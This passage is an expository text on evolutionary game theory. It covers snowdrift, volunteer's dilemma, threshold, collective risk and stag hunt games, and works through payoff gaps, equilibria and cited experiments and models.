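| Snowdrift | 200 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 100 − 200x | 0.5 | 0.48 |

The snowdrift payoffs are those of the example with b = 3 and c = 2, multiplied by 100. The prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with b = 400 and c = 100. Kümmerli and colleagues chose the numbers so that the four payoffs have the same average in both games. These numbers also keep greed at 100 in both games, while fear is 100 in the prisoner's dilemma and −100 in the snowdrift game. People cooperated much more in the snowdrift game, where they had nothing to fear, even though mutual cooperation earned them less than in the prisoner's dilemma.

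The cooperation rate of 0.48 is close to the predicted 0.5, but the rate alone cannot distinguish haphazard mixing from turn-taking. The prediction is for strangers who meet once, whereas these pairs met twelve times and could have taken turns shovelling. Players who did so would also cooperate exactly half the time, and would earn an average of 200 a round, as much as if both always cooperated. Their earnings over the twelve rounds would therefore be 2,400 each, compared with about 1,750 for players who independently shovelled 48 per cent of the time. The women averaged 1,737 and the men 1,745, which means that nobody shovelled in roughly 27 per cent of rounds, about as often as chance would predict. Some pairs may have coordinated while others clashed, but on average the players lost about as much of the possible earnings as the theory predicts.

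In the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated more than predicted for a single encounter, where the prediction is no cooperation. Repetition can explain this, because a player can respond to defection by defecting in the next round. Cooperation fell over the twelve rounds in both games, but the decline was no longer statistically significant when Kümmerli and colleagues excluded the first round. In both games, the players who earned most tended either to copy their partner's last move (tit-for-tat) or to repeat a move that had just worked and change one that had not (Pavlov).

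The experiment also bears on an older theory that men defect mainly out of greed and women mainly out of fear. If so, women should cooperate more than men in the snowdrift game, where greed is the only motive to defect, and about equally in the prisoner's dilemma. Kümmerli and colleagues instead found that pairs of women cooperated more than twice as often as pairs of men in the prisoner's dilemma, and women earned 1,441 on average against the men's 783. In the snowdrift game there was no significant difference. With 19 women and 29 men in each game, these results are weak evidence for any general claim about the sexes, but they do count against the simple version of the theory.

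The prizes are another reason for caution. Only the top four players in each game won money, which gave students an incentive to gamble on a high rank instead of maximising average earnings. Kümmerli and colleagues acknowledge that other rewards might change how much people cooperate, but expect both games to shift in the same way. That is plausible, and would preserve the comparison between the games, but the match with 0.5 could still be affected because it depends on the level of cooperation.

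In a later series of experiments, Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, let people punish one another in snowdrift games and compared mild with severe punishments that cost the punisher the same. Severe punishment was more effective only under very adverse conditions, when people would hardly have cooperated without it. This fits a game in which the payoff gap already favors cooperators when cooperation is low, so that a good part of the population cooperates without the threat of punishment.

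## Groups of more than two: how the gain from cooperating depends on how many others cooperate

When several drivers meet at a snowed-in crossroads, each driver's gain from shovelling depends on how many of the others also shovel. In a pair, the other player either cooperates or defects, and the payoff gap is a straight line between the gains in those two cases. In a group of N, a player can have anywhere from 0 to N − 1 cooperating co-players, so the gain sequence has N entries, d_0 to d_(N−1). The payoff gap is still the binomial average of these gains, which makes it a polynomial in x of degree up to N − 1, so there can be as many as N − 1 mixed equilibria. In groups of more than five there is usually no formula for these equilibria, but one can often work out what the population will do without solving the polynomial.

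### Reading the outcome from the signs

Peña and colleagues show that the signs of the gains largely determine which outcomes are stable. When cooperators are very rare, almost no player has a cooperating co-player, so d_0 determines the payoff gap. When nearly everyone cooperates, d_(N−1) determines it. Full defection is therefore stable exactly when the first nonzero gain is negative, and full cooperation exactly when the last nonzero gain is positive.

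For the region in between, go along the sequence, skip any zeros and count how often the sign changes. The number of mixed equilibria equals this count or falls short of it by an even number. (A point where the gap touches zero without crossing it counts twice.)

The reason is a rule about polynomials that goes back to Descartes. Let y = x/(1 − x), the ratio of cooperators to defectors. Each gain d_k enters g(x) multiplied by C(N−1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(N−1−k). Dividing g(x) by (1 − x)^(N−1), which is positive, leaves its sign unchanged and gives

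Σ C(N−1, k) d_k y^k.

The coefficients of this polynomial have the same signs as the gains. By Descartes' rule, the number of positive solutions equals the number of sign changes among the coefficients or is smaller by an even number. Each positive y corresponds to one x between 0 and 1.

| Signs of the gains, in order | Full defection | Full cooperation | Mixed equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| All − | Stable | Unstable | None |
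| All + | Unstable | Stable | None |
| + then − | Unstable | Unstable | One, stable |
| − then + | Stable | Stable | One, unstable |
| −, then +, then − | Stable | Unstable | Two if the gap rises above zero, the lower unstable and the upper stable; none if it stays below |
| +, then −, then + | Unstable | Stable | Two if the gap falls below zero, the lower stable and the upper unstable; none if it stays above |

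If the gain from cooperating changes sign only once as the number of other cooperators rises, the game has exactly one mixed equilibrium, because the number of mixed equilibria can fall below the number of sign changes only by an even number. Such games behave like two-player games, however large the group.

With two sign changes, the number of mixed equilibria also depends on the sizes of the gains. Suppose that cooperating is better than defecting only when exactly two co-players cooperate. In a group of five, that happens at most 37.5 per cent of the time, when half the population cooperates. The highest value of the gap shows whether the gain in that case can outweigh the losses in the others. If this value is above zero, the gap crosses zero once as it rises and once as it falls. If it is exactly zero, there is one mixed equilibrium, which a population can approach from above but leaves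 after any small drop in cooperation. When the order of the signs is reversed, the lowest value of the gap matters instead. The three-player game in the previous section, with gains of 1, −0.2 and 1, has two sign changes but no mixed equilibrium because its gap never falls below 0.4.

The rule becomes less informative as the number of sign changes grows. If the gain starts positive and changes sign three times, neither full defection nor full cooperation is stable, but there may be one or two stable mixtures. However, most games that biologists and economists have studied have at most two sign changes.

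### Diminishing, increasing and S-shaped returns

Suppose all group members receive the same benefit, which depends on the number of contributors, and each contributor pays c. A player who switches to contributing then gains the benefit that one more contributor adds for each member, minus c. In the linear public goods game, every contributor adds the same amount, so this gain doesn't depend on how many others contribute. If each contributor adds less than the one before, the gain falls as more others contribute. If it changes sign, it goes from positive to negative, which gives a stable mixture of contributors and defectors. If each contributor adds more than the one before, the gain rises. If it changes sign, it goes from negative to positive, and the result depends on the initial share of contributors.

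Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, put both cases into one formula. The first contributor adds b/N to every member's payoff, the second adds wb/N, the third w²b/N, and so on. When w is below 1 they speak of discounting, as when hungry cells become saturated with food. When w is above 1 they speak of synergy, as when a reaction speeds up more than proportionally with the amount of enzyme. The gains are d_k = (b/N)w^k − c, and their binomial average is

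g(x) = (b/N)(1 − x + wx)^(N−1) − c.

If the gap changes sign, it does so at x* = [1 − (cN/b)^(1/(N−1))]/(1 − w). For groups of five with c = 1, four pairs of values give four different outcomes:

| b | w | Gains, from d_0 to d_4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | −0.40 rising to −0.12 | Everyone defects |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.40 rising to 2.04 | Cooperation takes over from any start above 27% |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.20 falling to 0.06 | Everyone cooperates |
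| 6 | 0.8 | 0.20 falling to −0.51 | Stable mixture with 22% cooperators |

The within-group difference is −1 in every row, so it gives no hint of the outcome.

Larger groups generally favour defection in this model. The benefit b is split among more people, so each contributor gets back less. With discounting, a contributor in a large group may also be adding to a benefit that is already close to its limit. To isolate this second effect, suppose that the first contributor always adds 1.2 for each member and that w = 0.9. The second contributor adds 1.08, which still covers a cost of 1, but the third adds only 0.97. Cooperators therefore take over completely in pairs, but some defectors persist in groups of three or more.

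More complicated interactions can produce a second mixed equilibrium. In one variant, defectors compete with one another for the benefit, which helps cooperators by making it less profitable to join the defectors. For example, a defector in a group of three might keep only a fifth of the benefit if the group contains another defector. With b/N = 0.9, c = 1 and w = 0.8, the gain from cooperating is then −0.1, 0.44 or −0.42 when zero, one or two of the others cooperate. The population settles at about 66 per cent cooperators if it starts above 11 per cent. Without the competition, all three gains would be negative and cooperators would die out.

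In another variant, cooperators and defectors draw different benefits from the same resource, cooperators with factor w and defectors with factor v. Hauert and colleagues wrote that this could produce up to N − 1 mixed equilibria, but Peña and colleagues show that there are never more than two. When the number of other cooperators rises from k to k + 1, the gain from cooperating changes by an amount proportional to w^(k+1) − v^k, which changes sign at most once as k increases. The gain therefore switches between rising and falling at most once, so it can change sign at most twice.

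Many collective tasks plausibly have S-shaped returns, where the first and last contributors add little and those in the middle add a lot. Suppose that successive contributors in a group of five add 0.2, 0.8, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2 to each member's payoff. If the cost of cooperating is below 0.2, each contributor gains more than the cost, and everyone ends up cooperating. Between 0.2 and 1.025, the population has a tipping point and, above it, a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. At a cost of 0.5, cooperation dies out if it starts below 12 per cent and settles at 88 per cent if it starts above. When the cost exceeds 1.025, everyone ends up defecting, whatever the starting level.

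The upper limit is well below 1.6, the amount that the third contributor adds. At a cost of 1.1, the gains from cooperating with zero to four cooperating co-players are −0.9, −0.3, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.9, so a player with exactly two cooperating co-players should still cooperate. But even when half the population cooperates, which is when players most often have exactly two cooperating co-players, the average gain is −0.075.

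### One shoveller is enough

*Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2008) extends the snowdrift game to N drivers. If anyone shovels, the road opens, every driver gets b, and those who shovel split the total cost c equally. A driver gains b − c by shovelling if nobody else does, and loses c/(k + 1) by joining k others. With b = 3 and c = 2 in a group of five, the gain from shovelling is 1, −1, −0.67, −0.5 or −0.4 when 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 others shovel, respectively.

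*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced the game of that name, in which each volunteer instead bears the full cost c. For example, one witness calling an ambulance is enough, but a second call takes as much effort as the first. The gains from cooperating are now 1, −2, −2, −2 and −2.

Both sequences change sign once, from positive to negative, so each game has a single stable mixture for any group size. The same holds for any other rule that sets how much payoff volunteers give up, provided that a lone volunteer gains more than she gives up and that additional volunteers still give up something.

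The payoff gaps are

- shared cost: g(x) = b(1 − x)^(N−1) − c[1 − (1 − x)^N]/(Nx)
- full cost: g(x) = b(1 − x)^(N−1) − c

In both, the first term is b times the chance that none of the others volunteers, which is the benefit a player expects to lose by refusing. The second is the expected cost of volunteering. Chan, Yin and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of cooperation in well-mixed N-person snowdrift games*, describe the equilibrium of the shared-cost game as a balance between these two terms.

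Setting each gap to zero for b = 3 and c = 2 gives the following:

| Group size | Shared cost: volunteers | Nobody volunteers | Average payoff | Full cost: volunteers | Nobody volunteers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1.50 | 33% | 44% | 1 |
| 5 | 17% | 40% | 1.57 | 10% | 60% | 1 |
| 10 | 8% | 43% | 1.59 | 4% | 64% | 1 |
| Very large | 0.76 per group | 47% | 1.60 | 0.41 per group | 67% | 1 |

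As the group grows, each person becomes less likely to volunteer, and the drop is large enough that the job is less likely to get done even though more people could do it. The clearest example is the volunteer's dilemma, in which volunteering costs 2 and brings a benefit of 3 only when all the others refuse. People are therefore indifferent between volunteering and refusing when the chance that all the others refuse equals the cost divided by the benefit, or two thirds. In a group of two, each person refuses two thirds of the time. In a group of five, each has to refuse about 90 per cent of the time for the chance that the other four all refuse to be two thirds.

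So the probability that none of the others volunteers is c/b in a group of any size. The task is left undone if the remaining player also refuses, which she does more often in a large group. The chance that nobody volunteers is thus 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.44 in a pair and 0.67 × 0.90 = 0.60 in a group of five. Diekmann connects this result with what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander leaves it to the others to help. The result follows from the model without assuming any such psychology, since every player responds correctly to how often others volunteer.

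A volunteer who bears the full cost always earns b − c = 1. At the equilibrium defectors earn the same, so the average payoff is 1 in groups of every size. A person could earn that much alone, so at the equilibrium people gain nothing from being in a group. If each group of five had exactly one volunteer, its members would average 2.6.

Sharing the cost makes people better off, but the proportion of cooperators is a misleading measure of welfare in this game when group sizes differ. From pairs to groups of five, that proportion falls by two thirds while the average payoff rises slightly, from 1.50 to 1.57. A shoveller's expected cost falls from 1.50 to 1.43 because she is more likely to have help. Cooperators and defectors earn the same in equilibrium, so the risk from refusing must fall too, and the chance that all the others refuse drops from 50 to 48 per cent. Defectors therefore get home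 slightly more often, which raises the payoff for everyone.

Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed the shared-cost game before Zheng and colleagues did, and tested it with a questionnaire mailed to students in Berne. As the theory predicts, people were more willing to volunteer when they could share the cost. But the predicted numbers fitted poorly, even after Weesie and Franzen allowed for attitudes to risk. The equilibria in the table are therefore best read as showing the direction in which group size and cost sharing change behaviour.

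There is also a disagreement about how fast cooperation declines in large groups with a shared cost. Zheng and colleagues find that the share of cooperators falls in proportion to 1/N, and give 2(1 − c/b)/[(N − 1)(2 − c/b)] as its value. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, confirm the 1/N decline but show that this formula is accurate only when c is close to b. In general the expected number of cooperators per group approaches the y that solves

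y/(e^y − 1) = c/b.

For c/b = 2/3 this is 0.76, while the older formula gives 0.5. For an easier job, with c/b = 0.2, it is 2.7, while the older formula gives 0.9.

### When a larger group does better

The decline in success with group size depends on assumptions that can fail, including the assumption that volunteers divide the work but don't reduce the total. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) lets the cost to each volunteer fall exponentially with the number of volunteers, and finds that larger groups can then succeed more often if the cost of volunteering is low. Suppose that the benefit is 1 and that the cost is 0.1 for a lone volunteer, 0.01 each for two, 0.001 each for three, and so on. At the mixed equilibrium, a pair has no volunteers about once in 8,000 games, and a group of five about once in 52,000. The larger group succeeds more often, but in this example failure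 is already so rare in a pair that the difference hardly matters.

Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, drop the assumption that everyone faces the same cost. The chance of success can still rise or fall as the group grows, but welfare per person never falls. In the limit, everyone does as well as a person with the lowest possible cost would do alone. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost, an advantage that models with identical players leave out.

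Group size may also vary from one encounter to the next. In Fontanari and Santos's model, people move between groups and are sometimes alone. A person who is alone should always do the work if b exceeds c, because nobody else will do it. Suppose that drivers with b = 3 and c = 2 face the snow alone in a fraction q of cases and in pairs otherwise. The gap becomes 1 − 2(1 − q)x. Once q reaches one half, the gap is positive at every x below 1, so defectors disappear. In their model, defectors can disappear even though people do not know in advance whether they will be alone.

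The level of cooperation also depends on how people choose groups. If lone individuals join groups at a rate proportional to group size, some cooperation survives even as the average group grows without limit, because many small groups remain. If they join all groups at the same rate, cooperation vanishes in that limit.

Unlike strangers who meet only once, neighbours who share a road and meet repeatedly need not play the mixed strategy. When volunteers share a fixed total cost, extra volunteers do not raise that total, so any outcome with at least one volunteer is efficient. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) shows that a group that plays indefinitely can sustain any of these outcomes if its members care enough about the future. The threat that cooperation will end for good deters them from deviating.

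### When the job takes several workers

Some jobs are too big for one person. Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, give the examples of an Amish community building a church and neighbours stacking sandbags before a flood. In their game, nobody benefits unless at least M people work. If k people work and k is at least M, they split the effort c equally and each loses c/k. If k is less than M, each person working does as much as they can, loses c/M and gains nothing.

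When k others cooperate, cooperating changes a player's payoff by −c/M if k < M − 1, by b − c/M if k = M − 1, and by −c/(k + 1) if k ≥ M. For M between 2 and N − 1, this change is therefore negative at first, then positive, then negative again as k increases. When cooperators are rare, their work is mostly wasted, so an unstable equilibrium appears at a lower fraction of cooperators than the stable one.

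With b = 3, c = 2 and groups of five:

| Workers needed (M) | Cooperation dies out below | Stable share of cooperators | Chance the job gets done | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 17% | 60% | 1.57 |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 83% | 2.14 |
| 3 | 26% | 79% | 93% | 2.41 |
| 4 | 41% | 96% | 99% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 2.60 |

A higher threshold M makes cooperation harder to start, but people who get past the tipping point do better. The total work is the same in every row, and with a higher M no one can end up doing a large part of it. Defecting also becomes riskier. When one worker is enough, a defector can usually count on somebody else, but a group that needs four workers out of five can tolerate only one defector. When all five are needed, a single defector makes the group fail, and the game is a stag hunt.

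The threshold can even make a job feasible when its total cost exceeds what any one person would get from it. If c rises to 4 while b stays at 3, nobody would shovel if one worker were enough. But when the job needs four of the five, each worker's share of the cost is at most 1, and a population that starts above 58 per cent cooperators settles at about 90 per cent.

Souza and colleagues prove that for each N and intermediate M there is a critical ratio c/b below which the two mixed equilibria exist and above which defection always wins. Their proof is long, but Peña and colleagues prove the result in a few lines, for any pattern of costs. Raising c lowers the gain from cooperating however many others cooperate, so it also lowers the maximum of the payoff gap, which can therefore cross zero only once.

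If each contributor bears a fixed cost c that is not shared, the payoff gap is b times the probability of being pivotal, minus c. A player is pivotal when exactly M − 1 of the others contribute. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, use this version to test the economist Mancur Olson's claim that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". They hold M fixed above one and let the group grow. Each added member lowers both the probability of success and the average payoff at the stable mixture, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma added members do not lower the average payoff.

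The decline can end in a collapse of cooperation. If a job needs two workers and c is 40 per cent of b, the chance of being pivotal in a group of seven can reach 40.2 per cent, just enough to make contributing worthwhile. In a group of eight it never exceeds 39.7 per cent, and the stable mixture disappears. For c below about 37 per cent of b, groups of any size can keep some cooperation. When costs are low, large groups may contain more contributors on average than smaller ones and still fail more often, because the number of contributors varies more from group to group.

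Olson's claim holds only in part if the threshold grows with the group. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) models tasks that succeed as long as no more than a fixed number of people shirk. A company's computer network, for instance, may survive a few careless employees but not many. Suppose cooperating costs 0.2b and the task tolerates two shirkers. In groups of four, 69 per cent of people cooperate at the stable mixture, which is reached if more than 8 per cent cooperate at the start. In groups of twenty, the stable share is 94 per cent, but at least 83 per cent must cooperate at the start to reach it. If groups of twenty needed only two workers, as groups of four do, the stable share would be 13 per cent. As groups grow further with the number of tolerated shirkers fixed, the stable share approaches 100 per cent, while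 the range of starting points that lead to it shrinks to nothing. Average payoff falls throughout, so Olson is still right about the payoff.

A threshold can also arise from how people respond to one another. Suppose that in a repeated linear public goods game, reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue as long as at least M members contributed in the round before, while defectors never contribute. The payoff gap between contributing and not contributing is constant within each round, but a reciprocator who brings the number of contributors up to M keeps the other reciprocators contributing. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke show that this repeated game is equivalent to a threshold game. With N = 5, F = 3, c = 1 and M = 3, reciprocators can persist only if the group expects more than about two further rounds. With five further rounds, reciprocators do better than defectors only when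 they make up between 16 and 61 per cent of the population, so they settle at 61 per cent from any start above 16 per cent.

### Who pays when the group falls short

The tipping point in these games exists because cooperators lose something when too few others cooperate. It should therefore disappear if cooperators give something up only when the group succeeds, as in a pledge drive that returns the money if it misses its target.

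The gains in the game of Souza and colleagues confirm this. With b = 3, c = 2, N = 5 and M = 3, they are −0.67, −0.67, 2.33, −0.5 and −0.4. A refund changes the first two to zero. The rule skips zeros, so the first sign is now positive and the sign changes only once. The only mixed equilibrium is stable, at 80 per cent cooperators. The refund barely changes the stable share, which was 79 per cent without it, but the population now reaches that share from any start that includes some cooperators, instead of only from above 26 per cent.

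Refunds do not completely solve the problem of getting started, because cooperators have only a tiny advantage when they are rare. A player benefits from cooperating only if exactly two of the other four cooperate. When 1 per cent of the population cooperates, this happens about six times in 10,000, and the payoff gap is 0.0014. Under the replicator equation, cooperators would take about 380 units of time to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. In the two-player snowdrift game with the same b and c, a population that starts with 1 per cent cooperators gets close to its stable mixture in about 8 units. The refund removes the barrier, but while cooperators are rare, even a very small extra cost of pledging would bring it back.

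A refund also does not eliminate the remaining defectors, who persist because a player who joins a team that is already large enough pays a share of the cost and gets nothing in return. If the group needs every member to cooperate, no team can be larger than necessary. The gains from cooperating are then 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2.6 as the number of other cooperators rises from 0 to 4, and the refund leads to full cooperation from any mixed starting point.

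Under the opposite scheme, cooperators lose their contribution only when the group fails. For M = 3 the gains become −0.67, −0.67, 3, 0 and 0. Cooperation again has a tipping point, at about 22 per cent, but above it everyone ends up cooperating, because cooperators lose nothing by joining a successful group. Refunds are easy to arrange when contributions are money that somebody can hold until the total is known. They are much harder when the contribution is work, since an hour spent stacking sandbags cannot be given back.

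## The collective risk game

People also cooperate to protect what they have or expect to have. Farmers beside a river can build a dam together, but if too few help, a flood may destroy the harvest. The collective risk game describes this kind of problem. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced it in 2008 as a laboratory experiment about climate change. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) presented the evolutionary version that many later papers use.

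Each of N players starts with an endowment B. A cooperator contributes a fraction c of it, so that the cost is now cB, and a defector contributes nothing. If at least M of the N players contribute, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If fewer than M do, all the members of the group lose what they have left with probability r, which is the risk. Contributions are not refundable, and any contributors beyond the first M add nothing. Santos and Pacheco use these average payoffs:

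| | At least M contribute | Fewer than M contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | B − cB | (1 − r)B − cB |
| **Defector** | B | (1 − r)B |

In both columns, a cooperator's payoff is cB less than a defector's, so the within-group difference is −cB in every group that contains both types. The difference is also constant in the linear public goods game.

The gain from switching is not constant. Suppose that exactly k of a player's N − 1 co-players contribute. If k is M − 1, the player is pivotal. By contributing she ends up with B − cB, and by defecting she ends up with (1 − r)B on average, so contributing gains her (r − c)B. For any other k the group succeeds or fails whatever she does, and she only loses her contribution:

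- d_k = (r − c)B if k = M − 1
- d_k = −cB for every other k

In a large population with a fraction x of cooperators, the chance of being pivotal is

Γ(x) = C(N−1, M−1) x^(M−1) (1 − x)^(N−M),

and the average of the gains is

g(x) = B[rΓ(x) − c].

Cooperators earn more than defectors when the chance of being pivotal exceeds c/r, which Santos and Pacheco call the cost-to-risk ratio. The endowment affects how fast the population changes but not where it ends up.

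This is the payoff gap of a threshold game with a fixed contribution, the kind Nöldeke and Peña analysed. The benefit is rB, which is the expected loss that a successful group avoids, and the cost is cB. The replicator equation gives the same result whether the benefit is a loss avoided or a gain made, although people may feel differently about the two.

### How much risk is enough

Take the example that Santos and Pacheco use most, with groups of six, a threshold of three and a contribution of a tenth of the endowment. A player is pivotal when exactly two of the five others contribute, so

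Γ(x) = 10x²(1 − x)³.

This chance peaks at 0.3456, when x = 0.4. Contributing can therefore earn more than defecting only if 0.3456r is more than 0.1, which requires a risk above about 0.29. Below that, defectors earn more in every mixed population, and cooperation dies out from any starting mix.

Above the critical risk, the payoff gap crosses zero twice, as in the threshold snowdrift game. The lower equilibrium is unstable and the upper one is stable. Peña and colleagues call this pattern bistable coexistence because the population ends either in full defection or in a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors.

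| Risk r | Cooperation dies out below | Stable share of cooperators | Chance the group succeeds | Average payoff there | Average payoff if nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always | 0% | 0% | 80% of B | 80% of B |
| 0.3 | 34% | 46% | 58% | 83% of B | 70% of B |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% | 86% | 87% of B | 50% of B |
| 0.75 | 15% | 70% | 93% | 88% of B | 25% of B |
| 1 | 12% | 74% | 95% | 88% of B | 0 |

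The starting barrier and the lasting mixture both arise because a player is seldom pivotal when cooperators are very rare or very common. She is pivotal when exactly two of her five co-players contribute, which happens in about one game in a thousand if either 1 per cent or 95 per cent of the population cooperate. Her contribution is almost always wasted in both cases, because too few others contribute in the first and enough others already do in the second.

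Players would do better than in the stable mixture if every group had exactly three contributors. They would then keep 95 per cent of the endowment on average. In the stable mixture at r = 0.5, they keep 87 per cent, because some groups fall short and many others have more contributors than they need.

In this example, doubling the risk from 0.5 to 1 slightly raises the average payoff if the population starts above the barrier. A group that fails at the higher risk loses everything for certain, but the share of contributors rises from 63 to 74 per cent, and the chance that a group fails drops from about 14 to 5 per cent. If the population starts below the barrier, the higher risk makes it much worse off.

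At low risk, however, a population can fail to cooperate even though cooperation would be worthwhile. Everyone is better off if all contribute than if nobody does whenever the risk r exceeds c, which is 0.1 here. When r is between 0.1 and 0.29, the population would gain from full cooperation but cannot sustain any cooperation.

### Raising the threshold

The threshold M determines the type of game. With M = 1, a player is pivotal when nobody else contributes. The gain from contributing is (r − c)B in that case and −cB otherwise, which is the volunteer's dilemma. If r exceeds c, there is no starting barrier, because a lone cooperator always meets the threshold. With M = N, a player is pivotal when everybody else contributes. The gain is then positive if r exceeds c, but it is −cB in all other cases, and the game is a stag hunt.

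With groups of six, c = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the six possible thresholds give:

| Threshold M | Critical risk | Cooperation dies out below | Stable share of cooperators | Chance the group succeeds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Never | 28% | 86% | 90% of B |
| 2 | 0.24 | 5% | 46% | 84% | 88% of B |
| 3 | 0.29 | 20% | 63% | 86% | 87% of B |
| 4 | 0.29 | 37% | 80% | 91% | 87% of B |
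| 5 | 0.24 | 54% | 95% | 97% | 89% of B |
| 6 | 0.10 | 72% | 100% | 100% | 90% of B |

As Santos and Pacheco found, a higher threshold raises both equilibria, just as it does in the threshold snowdrift game.

The critical risk, by contrast, is highest for the middle thresholds and lowest at the two extremes. With a threshold of one, a player is almost sure to be pivotal if nearly everyone defects, and with a threshold of six, if nearly everyone cooperates. With a threshold of three or four, she is pivotal only when an intermediate number of others contribute. The number of contributors varies a lot between randomly formed groups, so no population makes any one intermediate number very likely.

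The table also has a symmetry, because the chance of being pivotal with threshold M when a fraction x of the population cooperates equals the chance with threshold N + 1 − M when a fraction x defects. Thresholds 3 and 4 therefore have the same critical risk, and their equilibria are mirror images, at 20 and 63 per cent cooperators for threshold 3 and 20 and 63 per cent defectors for threshold 4. But the stable and unstable equilibria also swap places, so a population that starts with half its members cooperating keeps cooperating with any threshold up to four and stops cooperating with a threshold of five or six.

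Average payoff hardly depends on the threshold and is lowest at intermediate thresholds. In the threshold snowdrift game, players who passed the tipping point earned higher payoffs when the threshold was higher, because they shared a fixed total of work. But in the collective risk game each contributor pays cB regardless of how many others contribute, so a higher threshold makes success more expensive.

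### The N-person stag hunt

Two years before the risk model, Pacheco, Santos and two colleagues studied a related game in which contributions produce a gain, in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (2009). Each cooperator pays c, which is again an amount. If the number of contributors k is at least M, each group member receives kFc/N, as in the linear public goods game. With fewer contributors, the group produces nothing.

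The motivating example is how lionesses hunt in Etosha National Park in Namibia. Two of them attack a group of prey from the sides and drive it towards one or two others waiting in the centre. This kind of hunt needs at least three lionesses, and four do even better.

The gain from switching to cooperation is −c when fewer than M − 1 others cooperate, MFc/N − c when exactly M − 1 do, and Fc/N − c when M or more do. The gain is different when exactly M − 1 others cooperate because the pivotal player releases the return on all M contributions at once. The collective risk game differs in the last case, since another contributor adds nothing to a dam that already holds, while another lioness still adds to the catch.

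Whether a surplus contributor gains or loses therefore depends on F. In groups of six with a threshold of three:

- If F is below about 4.2, defection takes over from any start.
- If F is 5, cooperation dies out below 33 per cent and otherwise settles at 72 per cent.
- If F is 8, cooperation dies out below 22 per cent and otherwise takes over completely.

When F exceeds N, each contribution made after the group has passed the threshold returns more to the contributor than they put in, so nobody has a reason to stop contributing. This is the usual stag hunt, in which full cooperation is stable. When F and M are both below N, full cooperation is not stable, so the name "stag hunt" is misleading. Pacheco and colleagues deliberately include this case and illustrate it with an older example, "three in a boat, two must row". A passenger should row if exactly one of the others is rowing, and rest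 if both are. The collective risk game always has this second form when the threshold is below the group size.

### Would rational players defect?

Santos and Pacheco contrast the evolutionary approach with rational choice. They write that rational players who face the game once will defect "because Ds [defectors] always get a higher payoff in mixed groups", but argue that this reasoning ignores how behaviour changes in a population over time. Duong and colleagues give a similar intuition for the dilemma, that defecting brings the individual more but may lead the group to fail.

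The reason given is true but does not support the conclusion. It concerns the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors in the same group, whereas a rational player has to consider what she would gain by switching to cooperation. That gain is positive when she is pivotal and r exceeds c.

If B = 100, c = 0.1 and r = 0.5, and exactly three of six players contribute, the contributors end up with 90 each and the defectors with 100. If one of the contributors defects, only two remain and the group falls short. She then has an even chance of keeping 100 or nothing, which averages 50, less than the 90 she gets by contributing. Disliking risk would give her a further reason to contribute. A defector who starts to contribute drops from 100 to 90. No player can gain by changing only their own choice, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

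Any group with exactly M contributors is also at a Nash equilibrium when r exceeds c. Nöldeke and Peña note such equilibria in the equivalent threshold game and credit the analysis to Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal (1984). A group of six with a threshold of three has twenty of them, one for each way of choosing the three contributors. If M is above one, universal defection is a Nash equilibrium as well, so a rational player may defect. But rationality requires her to defect only when r is below c, because switching from defecting to contributing then always lowers her payoff.

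A weaker version of the remark is easier to defend, namely that twenty equilibria are little help to six strangers who cannot agree on which one to play. Each player has to estimate how likely she is to be pivotal, and at r = 0.5 she should contribute only if she puts the chance above 20 per cent. If she expects each of the others to contribute with the same probability, she should contribute when it is between about 0.20 and 0.63 and defect otherwise. These two probabilities are the mixed equilibria of the population, and also equilibria among rational players who all contribute with the same probability.

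Imitation and rational choice therefore do not conflict here, since the payoff gap is an average of the gains from switching. The evolutionary model adds an account of which equilibrium a population reaches from a given start. The escape from the tragedy of the commons mentioned in the paper's title comes from the risk, which makes a pivotal contribution worth its cost, so rational players could escape too.

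Agreeing on who will contribute lowers the minimum risk at which cooperation can survive from 0.29 to 0.1. At r = 0.2, for example, a pivotal player keeps 90 by contributing and an average of 80 by defecting, so a group that has named its three contributors can rely on them. In a population of strangers facing the same risk, cooperation dies out.

### Paying after losing everything

The rules of the game do not quite match the payoffs in the first table. Under the rules, members of an unlucky group lose their *remaining* endowments. A cooperator with B = 100 who contributes 10 then loses the other 90 and ends up with 0, the same as a defector who loses all 100. But the formula subtracts the contribution in every case, so the cooperator ends up with −10.

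If players can lose only what they have kept, a cooperator in a group that falls short averages (1 − r)(1 − c)B instead of (1 − r)B − cB. The gains from switching become:

- −(1 − r)cB if fewer than M − 1 others contribute
- (r − c)B if exactly M − 1 others contribute
- −cB if M or more others contribute

Only the first line has changed. A contribution to a failing group costs nothing if the disaster happens, because the player would have lost the money anyway. Writing L(x) for the chance that fewer than M − 1 of the others contribute, the gap is

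g(x) = B[rΓ(x) − c + rcL(x)].

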